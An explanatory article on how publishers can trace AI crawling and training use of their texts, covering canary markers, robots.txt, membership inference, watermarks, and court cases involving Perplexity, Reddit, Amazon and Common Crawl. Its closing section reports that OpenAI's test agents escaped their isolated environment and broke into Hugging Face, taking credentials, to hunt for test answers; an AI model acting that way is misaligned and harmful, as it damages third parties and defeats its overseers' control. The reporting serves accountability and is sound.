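Two weeks after a site went offline, the chatbots still repeated about 40% as many canaries as before. These must have come from stored copies, because the site no longer served any pages. The full ban made hardly any difference within two weeks.

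The last column doesn't prove that AI companies ignored the ban. The sites had been open to every crawler for two months before the ban, and a ban in robots.txt doesn't require anyone to delete existing copies. A company that fetched the page in February and never returned could repeat it in April without breaking the rule.

The canaries can't show when a company fetched the page, because each visitor kept the same set throughout the study. If Googlebot received a page with a painter from Harwick before the ban, it would have received the same detail during the ban. Changing the canaries on the day of the ban would have distinguished copies fetched before it from copies fetched during it. Chen and colleagues built this distinction into their test pages, whose codes change whenever the page does.

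Few newspapers ban every crawler, because most want Google to list their articles and so let Googlebot in. If Googlebot collects an article with permission and a chatbot takes the text from Google's results, no crawler has fetched a page it was forbidden to fetch. The editor may still object to the use, but would have to base the complaint on something other than the Disallow line in robots.txt.

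If every answer came from an old copy, the banned sites and the offline sites should have faded from the answers at about the same rate, but they didn't. Amazon's Nova returned nothing from the offline sites but kept repeating Amazonbot's version of the banned ones, and Meta's Llama and IBM's Granite showed a similar pattern. Some of these systems may have kept fetching pages during the ban, or they may remove a page from their index when its server stops responding but keep it when they lose permission to fetch it. The second explanation seems more likely for Amazonbot, because Liu and colleagues found that it obeyed robots.txt in their six-month test.

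By contrast, Perplexity returned nothing from the banned sites after two weeks, although it still repeated canaries from the offline ones. Perplexity may have noticed the ban and removed those pages. But each group had only ten sites, so the difference could also come from the sites themselves.

A site that bans crawlers from its first day would give much clearer evidence, because no permitted copy could exist. Seiden and colleagues didn't try this but suggest it as a next step. Cloudflare used domains closed to crawlers in its test of Perplexity, but it served every visitor the same content, so it had to infer from the timing which visitor had supplied the content in the answer. A different canary for each visitor would have identified that visitor directly.

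### How long providers keep a copy

The study by Chen and colleagues, the closest follow-up so far, measured how long AI services reuse a page after fetching it for a user. The researchers asked a service about a page on their own server, changed the page, and asked again later. They mostly tested the versions of these services that software developers use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
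| When answers began to show the new version | After about 30 minutes | After a day or more | After a day or more |
| Reused one customer's copy to answer another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response to "no-store", an instruction not to keep a copy | None | Fetched the page again each time, from 17 October 2026 | None |

The two studies probably measured different stores, which would explain why the result for OpenAI was 30 minutes here, while in the earlier study ChatGPT still repeated the painter's details after two weeks. Chen and colleagues gave each service the exact address of a page, so OpenAI fetched it with ChatGPT-User. Seiden and colleagues asked about a person by name, and ChatGPT answered from what OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, had collected. A deleted article could therefore disappear from one store within the hour and stay in the other for weeks.

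The same distinction explains why Claude appears as a customer of Brave in one study and uses its own fetcher, Claude-User, in the other. To check both routes, an editor would need to paste addresses and ask general questions, because pasted addresses alone would miss content supplied through search, and general questions alone might never trigger a direct fetch.

Because services share copies of a page between customers, the log shows how many times a service fetched the page but not how many answers used it. One visit from Claude-User could supply a single answer or a thousand. If an editor pastes the page's address into a chat and sees no request in the log, the service may still have used a copy it fetched for someone else earlier that day. Even after OpenAI had fetched the changed page, about 60% of its later answers still gave the old version.

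Copies can last much longer on real sites. When Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's service about 90 frequently updated homepages, 65% of the answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. The editor should therefore change the canaries on the day of the ban, then wait at least a week before treating a repeated canary as suspicious.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their evidence for this is weaker. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and they could not attribute any request for it to xAI's disguised fetcher. However, the researchers' own sites allowed all crawlers to access every page, so neither company could have violated a ban there. The result for ChatGPT-User suggests a change since 2024 and 2025, when ChatGPT requested the file in trap tests and went no further.

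### Placing canaries on a real site

A newspaper can show each visitor a slightly different article by varying details that nobody relies on, such as a reference number at the foot of the page or the choice between two equivalent phrases, but it can't vary facts such as the date of a flood. Equivalent phrases are nearly invisible to readers, but each choice carries little information. Ten such choices produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough to give each of 592 visitors a different one. A chatbot that paraphrases the article would remove most of these wording differences, so the method works best when an answer quotes at length.

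The canary also has to be where the service will read it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all missed text that a script added to the page and text in the hidden data blocks that many sites provide for search engines. xAI's service also read only the first half megabyte of a long page. A canary in ordinary text near the top of the page avoids all three problems.

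A decoy canary can show how an AI service reads a page. Advanced Web Ranking describes one from Search Engine World's trap test, a false reference number placed in the page's source code. An assistant that repeats the number has probably read the source code without running the page's scripts as a browser would. To learn which visit supplied the page, a site can use a visitor-specific canary.

If no canary appears, the editor has learned little, because the chatbot may have shortened the article, rounded a number or declined to answer. It may also have used another copy of the text. Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools and found that they cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles. If the newspaper licenses its flood story to a partner site, the partner's copy will contain whatever canary the newspaper sent with it, if any.

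Researchers also use canaries to test whether a model was trained on a text. That takes different evidence, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a canary that wasn't in its model's training data. If a provider agrees to investigate, its staff can also search their logs for the canary.

### Search visibility without AI use

Suppose the editor wants the archive to appear in Google's ordinary results but not in AI answers. The editor can request part of this in robots.txt by disallowing the AI crawlers but not Googlebot. But six chatbots from other companies repeated content that Googlebot had collected, and the file contains no instruction for Googlebot to withhold its copy from them.

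| What the editor does | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Disallows AI crawlers by name | Supply through Google and Brave, disguised visitors, and copies collected earlier |
| Also disallows Google-Extended | The same routes, because this control covers Google's own AI products |
| Adds the shared training opt-out | AI answers, which the opt-out does not cover |
| Disallows Googlebot as well | Disguised visitors and old copies, and the archive gradually loses its place in search |

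With the option in the last row, the editor loses what they wanted to keep. Disallowing only the AI crawlers may still reduce traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School which found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

Few smaller companies seem to want this combination. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026. Of these, 467 mentioned no AI crawler. Only three blocked an AI search crawler, and all three cases were ambiguous. Startups usually want to be found, so the result is weak evidence about newspapers.

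Only the search engine in this chain could pass on the editor's wishes, by setting terms for those who buy its results. It has less power over companies that copy the results without asking. Google sued SerpApi to stop such copying, and a federal judge dismissed the remaining claims on 9 November 2026, according to Novaknown.

The editor can at least use canaries to work out where to complain. Suppose the newspaper disallows PerplexityBot, waits a few weeks, and then gives each visitor its own new canaries. If Perplexity repeats the canaries from PerplexityBot's copy, and the address in the log is genuine, the crawler fetched a forbidden page. If Perplexity repeats the canaries from Googlebot's copy, another robots.txt rule against PerplexityBot won't help, and the editor should ask Perplexity how it obtained that copy.

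## Marked content as a test of use in training

A chatbot that looks up a page may repeat its canary within the hour. Use in training takes much longer to detect. A company might collect the newspaper's flood article in January, train a model on it in June and release the model in the autumn. By then the article is one of billions of texts the model was trained on, and the model may never repeat any of it. If the model does describe the flood, it may have learned about it from a reader's blog.

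A marker has to appear in many documents to be usable. Large models often go through their training text only once, and Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) note in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* that such a model won't memorise a document word for word if it appears only once or twice. The editor also has to test a model that can't search the web, because a chatbot with search could look the marker up.

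### The BIG-bench canary

People who write tests for AI models have much the same problem as the editor. They publish questions and answers online, and a model that has trained on the answers gets a misleadingly high score. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of such tests, therefore came with a canary, a unique string of hexadecimal characters. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, the researchers wanted the string in every task and every discussion of the benchmark, so that developers could find those pages and leave them out of training.

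Nobody could guess the string, so a model that reproduces it without searching the web has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all reproduce it. In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that Gemini 3 Pro could also do so reliably, and the follow-up post on canary strings adds Claude Opus 4.5 to the list.

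The post on Gemini concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The string alone is weak evidence for that, because other benchmarks and blog posts about AI evaluation have copied it. The evidence about GPT-4 is better. According to a forum post quoted in *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), the base version of GPT-4 was tested on 19 BIG-bench tasks and perfectly recalled large portions of the code for several of them.

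Google doesn't filter out pages with canary strings, as Dave Orr confirmed for the follow-up post. The strings therefore don't work as an opt-out at Google, which looks for the benchmark questions themselves instead. The post calls this method weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers it stronger because it also catches copies that lack the string.

Anthropic filters its training data for the canary string, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, yet the model can recite it. Nobody outside the company knows how the string got in. Some pages may have displayed it in a form the filter didn't recognise. Anthropic also found that reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, had stayed in the training data, along with official solutions and answers written by AI models. A model may therefore have trained on text marked with a canary even if it can't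 recite the canary, because people copy the text without the string.

The newest evidence, from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), doesn't depend on canaries. The paper examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which developers build chatbots from, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt.

The editor can't use the BIG-bench string as a test, because it appears on so many other pages that a model could have learned it without training on the newspaper. The newspaper needs its own marker and a way to detect partial memory, since training may raise the probability a model assigns to a marker without enabling the model to reproduce it.

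### One published marker and 999 secret ones

Suppose the newspaper generates 1,000 nine-digit reference numbers, draws one at random, and prints it in every archive article. It keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the editor ranks all 1,000 numbers by the probability the model assigns to each.

The usual measure is the model's *loss*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a marker of *n* tokens to which the model assigns the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is

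−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

If each digit is one token and the model cannot predict the next one, it gives each digit a probability of about 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. If the model has memorised the number and gives each digit a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

If the published number has the lowest loss of all 1,000, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. This is the probability that the number would come first by luck if the model had never seen it. Seventh place would give 0.007, and 400th place would give 0.4, which is no evidence that the model has seen the number.

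The editor can rely on this calculation without knowing how the model works. The model may, for example, give higher probability to numbers with repeated digits. But only one of the 1,000 numbers can rank first, and a randomly drawn number that had no influence on the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, prove the general rule that with *N* equally likely markers, the chance that the published one ranks *k*th or better by luck is at most *k*/*N*.

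The guarantee holds only if the newspaper draws the number at random before publishing it and can prove this later. Otherwise a provider could object that the editor first looked up the number the model rated most likely and then called it the marker. The secret numbers must also not leak. The marker should mean nothing to readers, so that nobody has a reason to quote it elsewhere.

Testing many models weakens the result. If the editor tests 20 models that never saw the archive, the chance that at least one ranks the published number first is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 100,000 numbers instead of 1,000, it would be about 0.02%.

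### Early experiments with markers

The ranking method goes back to *The Secret Sharer* (2018), which used random canaries to measure how much language models memorise. In 2024, two teams adapted the idea for copyright holders.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted invented passages, or "traps", into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch. For long traps repeated many times, their detection score reached an AUC of 0.75, meaning that it ranked a trap the model had trained on above one it hadn't 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is far too weak to support an accusation based on one trap.

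Wei and colleagues used the randomised design, which gives a p-value. They tried two kinds of *data watermark*. One was a string of random characters at the end of each document. The other replaced letters in a randomly chosen pattern with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". In small models, longer random strings were easier to detect. Only the lookalikes interfered with one another when several owners used the method. Lookalikes would also be awkward for a newspaper, because readers who search a page for a word might not find it.

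Their most encouraging result came from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They tested for hashes, random-looking codes that were already on pages from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, so they didn't have to plant anything. They could reliably detect the hashes that occurred at least 90 times in BLOOM's training data.

### Why ordinary articles make poor evidence

The newspaper's existing articles carry no random marker, and copies of them may already be in many datasets. An editor may want to test directly whether a model was trained on these articles, which researchers call *membership inference*. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati et al., 2016) defined the basic task as deciding, given a record and access to a model, whether the record was in the model's training data.

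To tell whether a low loss on the flood article means the model trained on it, the editor would need to know how low the loss would be without that training. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can find this out for a large commercial model, because it would mean training the model again without the article. Researchers have used other texts for comparison instead, but each choice of text can mislead.

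| Comparison | Problem |
|---|---|
| Articles published after the model's training data ends | They mention new people and events, so the model finds them less familiar anyway. |
| Articles from just before and just after that date | The provider may have collected the newspaper's site much earlier, so the test could miss the use. The stated date may also be wrong. |
| Unpublished drafts of the same article | The final version usually reads better, and other sites may have quoted it. |

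Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter to illustrate the problem with drafts. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" equally likely, a model that never trained on the books would give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. Choosing text at random therefore isn't enough if publishing it changes what other people write. A nine-digit reference number avoids this problem because hardly anybody will discuss it.

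Similar texts also cause errors. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often misclassify a text as training data when the model has trained on a similar one. If a model trained on a rival paper's report on the flood, the test could wrongly indicate that it trained on the editor's article.

*Dataset inference*, proposed by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, tests a whole collection of texts at once to get a stronger signal. The owner supplies the suspect texts and a set of comparable texts that the model can't have seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) confirms that this works in a controlled setting, where both sets come from the same source. Real authors rarely have such a comparison set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tried the method on blog posts and found that small differences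 in topic and wording between the two sets were enough to cause false accusations. It also warns that a dishonest author could deliberately choose unsuitable comparison texts.

That paper's own solution is to have an AI model write the comparison texts. *The Reliability Gap* tested this solution on benchmarks and got the right answer in 12 of 32 cases, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The test mostly detected the difference between real and AI-written text. The problem largely disappeared with a much bigger collection, which gave the generator more text to learn from, so a publisher with a very large archive might do better than someone who wrote a short benchmark.

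### Three kinds of evidence that can hold up

Zhang and colleagues do accept tests based on random markers of the kind described above, watermarked text, and long passages that a model reproduces word for word.

A publisher can watermark text by having an AI model write or rephrase it while a secret key slightly favours certain words. Each choice looks natural, but over many sentences the favoured words appear too often to be a coincidence. A model trained on such text picks up some of this bias. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected it with high confidence when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) combines watermarking with the randomised design: the owner makes several watermarked versions of a text, publishes one and keeps the others for comparison. In its human study, most authors found the rephrased versions of their work acceptable.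 But the method can introduce errors, which a newspaper can't risk in its reporting, and it can't help with articles that are already online.

For old articles, the editor can check whether the model reproduces the text word for word. The chance of a false accusation is roughly the number of prompts the editor tried, divided by the number of plausible ways the text could have continued. If one of 1,000 prompts produces the next 50 tokens of an article exactly, and each token had only two plausible options, there were 2⁵⁰ possible continuations and the chance is about one in a trillion. This is only a rough guide, because real continuations aren't all equally likely. Reproducing a famous quotation or a standard legal notice proves little, because many pages contain them.

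### Tests that need only a chatbot's answers

Ranking markers by loss requires token probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models. Cui, Wei and colleagues therefore designed a marker that the editor can check by asking the model questions (*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, 2025). They invented a dish called Heritage Pie and gave it a country of origin, a protein, a vegetable and a fruit. They then had an AI model write many different texts about it.

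The researchers further trained OLMo-7B, an open model, on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus 1,000 of these documents. They then trained it to answer trivia questions, to test whether this would remove what it had learned about the pie. When they asked about the pie 100 times, it gave the right details 76.5% of the time.

Random choice also protects this test. If the editor draws each of the four details from a list of 50 options, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible combinations. A chatbot with no information about the pie may always answer France, because many pies are French, but it has only a 1 in 6.25 million chance of naming all four details correctly. Repeating the question doesn't multiply the evidence, because every answer depends on the same draw.

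The experiment was an easier test than real training would be, because the documents about the pie made up roughly 0.5% of the additional text. They would have been about one part in five million of the 2.5 trillion tokens in OLMo-7B's original training data. Cui and colleagues expect the method to work at full scale, partly because of the result for BLOOM, but they haven't trained a large model from scratch to check. To use the method, a newspaper would also have to publish false statements, even if it hid them from readers as the researchers suggest.

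Other recent methods differ in how much access they need:

| Method | What the tester needs | Result or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| *Winter Soldier* (2025) | The model's most likely next tokens, without their probabilities | Gives a p-value, but the owner has to publish texts designed to teach the model a secret response. |
| *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) | Text output, and the ability to train the model further on some of the texts | AUC of 0.979 on a model with 410 million parameters, compared with 0.789 for dataset inference. |
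| *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) | Text output only | Identifies text known to GPT-4, but knowing a text doesn't show which copy the model learned from. |
| *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) | Text output, and permission to write the start of the model's answer | Rivals several methods with full access. Some providers have withdrawn this feature for newer models. |

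Only *Winter Soldier* requires the owner to prepare the text in advance. The other three could be used on the newspaper's old articles, but they still face the problem of finding a fair comparison. *Uncovering the Tells* compares texts from different periods and acknowledges that this may distort the result. It also states that evidence from outside a model cannot by itself prove that a provider trained on particular data. This is too pessimistic for a randomised marker, but it is right about the paper's own method, which uses no random draw. Better models may make such tests harder, because a capable model can predict the next words of an article it has never seen.

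### How many copies a marker needs

No study gives a number of copies that works for every model. The number needed depends on the size of the model, the amount of other training text, and the kind of marker.

| Marker | Model | Copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | BLOOM-176B | At least 90 | Wei and colleagues detected them reliably. |
| Random characters | Small models trained on 100 million tokens | About 200 | Further copies added little. |
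| Invented facts | A model with 160 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens | 256 | Cui and colleagues found a significant result at every text length they tried. |
| Invented facts | OLMo-7B with further training | 1,000 | The model gave 76.5% correct answers. |

More training data dilutes a marker. When Cui and colleagues increased the training text from 100 million to as much as 1 billion tokens, the same number of marked documents left a weaker trace. But Wei and colleagues found that a marker can stay strong if the model grows along with its data.

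These numbers affect where the editor should put the marker. A different reference number for each article would show which articles the model had trained on, but each number would probably appear too rarely in training for the model to memorize it. The same number repeated across thousands of articles is much easier to detect, though it can only show that some of them were in the training data.

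Repeating a marker creates another difficulty, because developers routinely remove duplicate text. Anthropic lists deduplication among the cleaning steps for its 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Cui and colleagues tested three kinds of marker against common filters. A filter that removes long repeated passages deleted about half of the identical 100-word paragraphs but missed random strings of ten characters, which were too short to trigger it. A filter written to find markers caught both. The varied texts about the pie got past every filter.

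*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests a compromise: repeating a passage with small changes so that ordinary deduplication doesn't recognise the copies. But a developer determined to remove such traps could still do so.

Punctuation can affect whether text is kept for training. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran generated web pages through the filters behind FineWeb, a public training dataset. The filters kept 91.9% of pages with normal punctuation, but only 16.4% when the researchers removed the punctuation at the end of each paragraph. A reference number alone on the last line of an article might therefore be filtered out before training, so the editor would do better to put it in a complete sentence within the text.

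### Searching public archives

Newspaper articles can reach a model through Common Crawl, which publishes an index of the pages it has collected and the pages themselves. The editor can search the index for the newspaper's pages without testing any model. The newspaper's robots.txt doesn't name Common Crawl's crawler, so the crawler may have taken the whole archive with permission.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used Common Crawl to study tools that website owners set up against AI crawlers. Some trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and others feed it text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers collected 173 possible addresses from Reddit and kept the eight that people had described as serving such material publicly. They looked up each address in Common Crawl's index, then downloaded and read every archived page, because the archive might have stored an error message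 or an ordinary blog post.

Three of the eight addresses had supplied generated material. In six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl captured it 704 times and stored 564 distinct documents. Material at the other addresses was online but missing from the archive. For example, one site blocked AI crawlers, and another used a script to display its text, so Common Crawl saved the page without the text.

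The researchers then looked for the material in FineWeb, a dataset built from Common Crawl. Only one of the three sites, a maze made with a tool called Nepenthes, had been captured early enough to be included. They searched two crawls from 2025, which contained 36 captures of the maze and more than 443 million FineWeb documents, and found one maze page. Its timestamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. When they ran archived maze pages through FineWeb's filters, 3% passed, so they should have found about one page out of 36.

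An editor can follow the same steps with the newspaper's domain and reference number. Some open training datasets also have search tools. *Gaperon* (2025) describes using one, Infini-gram, to count how often questions from a well-known AI test appear in such data. If the editor finds the marker in FineWeb, any developer who trained on that part of the dataset very probably trained on the article. If it appears only in Common Crawl, the article was available to AI companies, but most pages there don't survive filtering. Companies with their own crawlers don't publish what they collect, so the editor can't search those collections.

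### From a marker to a broken rule

If a model has memorized the marker, then text from the newspaper reached its training data, but this doesn't show how the text got there. OpenAI, for example, could have obtained the archive without GPTBot. If the server gives each crawler its own marker, as in the retrieval tests, the memorized marker can show which crawler collected the text. However, there are then fewer copies of each marker, so every marker is harder to detect.

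A marker with a known publication date might also reveal a breach of the shared training opt-out, which no log can show. Suppose the newspaper has the opt-out in place and first prints a new reference number after 1 February 2027, when Microsoft begins to honour the opt-out. Copies that Microsoft collected earlier can't contain that number. If a later Microsoft model ranked the number first among 100,000, that would be strong evidence that Microsoft had trained on text collected after the opt-out took effect. Microsoft could still answer that it got the text from a third party, since the companies' promises don't cover text obtained that way.

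If the model shows no sign of the marker, the editor learns much less than if it does. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) tested five kinds of marker and detected 33% to 78% of them, depending on model size and how often the marker appeared. Suppose the editor thinks it equally likely that a company did or didn't train on the archive, and uses a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Share of real cases the test detects | Probability of training after a positive result | Probability of training after a negative result |
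|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.7% | 40% |
| 78% | 99.9% | 18% |

With the weaker test, a negative result only lowers the probability from 50% to 40%. The filters may have removed the marker while keeping the article, or the model may have trained on too few copies of the marker to memorise it. Failing to make a model reproduce an article is likewise weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the article. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* describes extractable text as only a lower bound on what a model has memorised, and a model doesn't memorise everything it trains on.

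## Disputes and incidents that turned on such evidence

An affected party with good evidence may still have to convince a judge, the public or the provider, as Reddit, Amazon and several news publishers have tried to do. In 2026, the Australian government and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could not confirm for themselves that OpenAI's agents had broken into their systems, because only OpenAI had the necessary records.

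### Reddit's test post

Reddit licenses its users' posts to OpenAI and Google, but not to Perplexity. In May 2024 it demanded that Perplexity stop using its content, no matter how Perplexity obtained it. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), Perplexity replied that it didn't train models on Reddit content and would respect Reddit's robots.txt. Reddit alleges that Perplexity then cited Reddit forty times as often as before.

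The fortyfold rise in Perplexity's citations of Reddit is weak evidence. Reddit got the figure from an outside observer, who guessed that the two companies had signed a licence. Citations might also have risen because more people were using Perplexity.

Reddit then tried a stronger test by creating a post that, by its own account, only Google's search crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the text. Reddit concluded that Perplexity or a scraping company had copied it from Google's search results. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and the scraping companies SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy.

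If Reddit set up the post as it says, the text almost certainly passed through Google. A few hours is too short to train a model on a new post, and Seiden and colleagues later found independently that Perplexity repeated facts their sites had given only to Googlebot. But the test doesn't show who carried the text from Google to Perplexity, and Reddit alleges only that Perplexity worked with "one or more" of the three companies. Reddit would also have to rule out a crawler posing as Googlebot.

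Reddit subpoenaed Google for records of the scraping. According to those records, SerpApi scraped about 1.84 billion results pages with Reddit content over 13 days in July 2025, Oxylabs 781 million and AWMProxy 482 million. These figures cover all of the companies' customers, so they don't show how many pages went to Perplexity. Google's records of who requested the page with the test post would be more useful.

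In January 2026, Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case. It complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and the alleged misconduct, and argued that Reddit couldn't hold it liable for merely buying scraped data (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026). SerpApi's founder said that Reddit's users had posted publicly and that Reddit now wanted to make money from their posts (PR Newswire, 2026).

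Reddit relies mainly on section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The measure here is SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep bots away from its search results. Reddit therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone disobeyed its robots.txt. Perplexity could have kept its promise about that file and still received the posts through Google.

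Judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit's main claims proceed on 31 July 2026. He held that Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity itself bypassed the measure, because it "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself" (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, another judge had dismissed a nearly identical claim by Google. Engelmayer distinguished the two cases by pointing to Reddit's licence with Google, which names specific prohibited uses, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026).

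At this stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true, so the court has not yet examined the test post as evidence. The case was still pending in early December 2026. Reddit has been unable to find AWMProxy, and the judge allowed the case to continue without it, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Perplexity has raised a free-speech defence.

### Amazon and an agent in the customer's browser

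The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity it would not authorise the company's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025.

Amazon seems to have found another way to recognise the Assistant. Rallies' *Amazon Wins Injunction Blocking AI Shopping Agent, Orders Customer Data Deletion* reports that Perplexity got around a technical block by Amazon in August 2025, but doesn't describe how the block worked. Amazon may have recognised the Assistant by its behaviour, since Wang and colleagues found that Comet pasted text into forms, whereas people typed it. Amazon also had a commercial reason to tell agents from people. According to EMARKETER's *AI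 shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon argued that it has to filter out fraudulent ad views caused by AI traffic before it charges advertisers.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

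The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. Its decision depended on how the Assistant works, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes from the opinion:

1. The user asks for an item on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.

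The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the Assistant's help, so Perplexity itself probably was not accessing it. This largely accepts Perplexity's view that its agent acts for the user. The reasoning fits a browser on the user's own computer better than an agent in a data centre, such as ChatGPT Agent. According to Retail Insight Network, the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents.

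The decision suggests that these two laws give a site owner little power to make an agent in a user's browser identify itself, but it doesn't settle whether an agent must do so. Amazon also says the Assistant broke its terms of service by not identifying itself, but the appeal was about computer access, not breach of contract. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon can continue its case without the order it had won.

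### What Common Crawl told publishers

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, says its crawler obeys robots.txt. Blocking the crawler doesn't remove pages already in the archive, so some publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete them.

In July 2023, the *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles. That November, a *Times* spokesperson said the paper was "pleased that Common Crawl complied", according to PPC Land. Two years later, Reisner, a reporter for *The Atlantic*, searched Common Crawl's archives and found many *Times* articles still there.

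Another organisation had received emails reporting that its removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Reisner found that none of the removal requests he examined seemed to have been fulfilled, according to a Mashable report reposted by CCStartup.

Publishers could have checked this without a subpoena or an AI company's help, because the archive is public. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes *The Atlantic* as also accusing Common Crawl of "masking the actual contents of its archives", so it would be safer for the newspaper editor to search the archived pages as well as the index.

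Common Crawl denies lying to publishers. It says it stores pages in a permanent file format and can't simply edit those files after publication. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, said nobody there had claimed the removals were "instantaneous or complete", Press Gazette reports.

The file format could well explain why removal was slow, but not how a removal described as 80% complete could leave the articles apparently untouched. The percentage may have measured preparatory work that had not yet changed the public files. The archives can show that an article is still there, but not what Common Crawl's staff believed when they wrote the emails.

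In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade group for US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, the latest public step in the dispute. According to Search Engine Land, the letter says Common Crawl told some publishers it was complying, but later blamed incomplete removals on technical costs and delays. The group's lawyers were still reviewing whether the earlier statements were misleading. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

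### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. Some of the agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The two companies learned what had happened separately:

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team saw an agent reach the internet without permission during training. |
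| 5 July | | Security staff opened an incident after agents disrupted an internal service. They missed the wider problem, and the tests later resumed. |
| 9–13 July | The intrusion took place. | |
| 13–16 July | Staff detected and contained it. | |
| 16 July | The company disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. | Staff asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. |
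| 19 July | | An alert led investigators to the agents' activity. |
| 20 July | Staff told OpenAI that they had already revoked the stolen credentials. | Investigators realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. |
| 21 July | | The company announced that its models were responsible. |

The May and early July entries come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The contacts on 16 and 20 July come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which summarises a talk by OpenAI. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the incident to 9 July, while Reuters reported 11 July. They may be counting different steps as the start, since OpenAI's timeline says an agent entered an application hosted by another company on 9 July and agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

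Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from an intrusion. The company established that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, and which credentials the system had touched. Even with excellent logs, it could not tell which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an openly available model without restrictions. The models responsible were OpenAI's own, running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards.

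Its investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they could run on their own machines. A small publisher might not have the equipment or staff to do the same.

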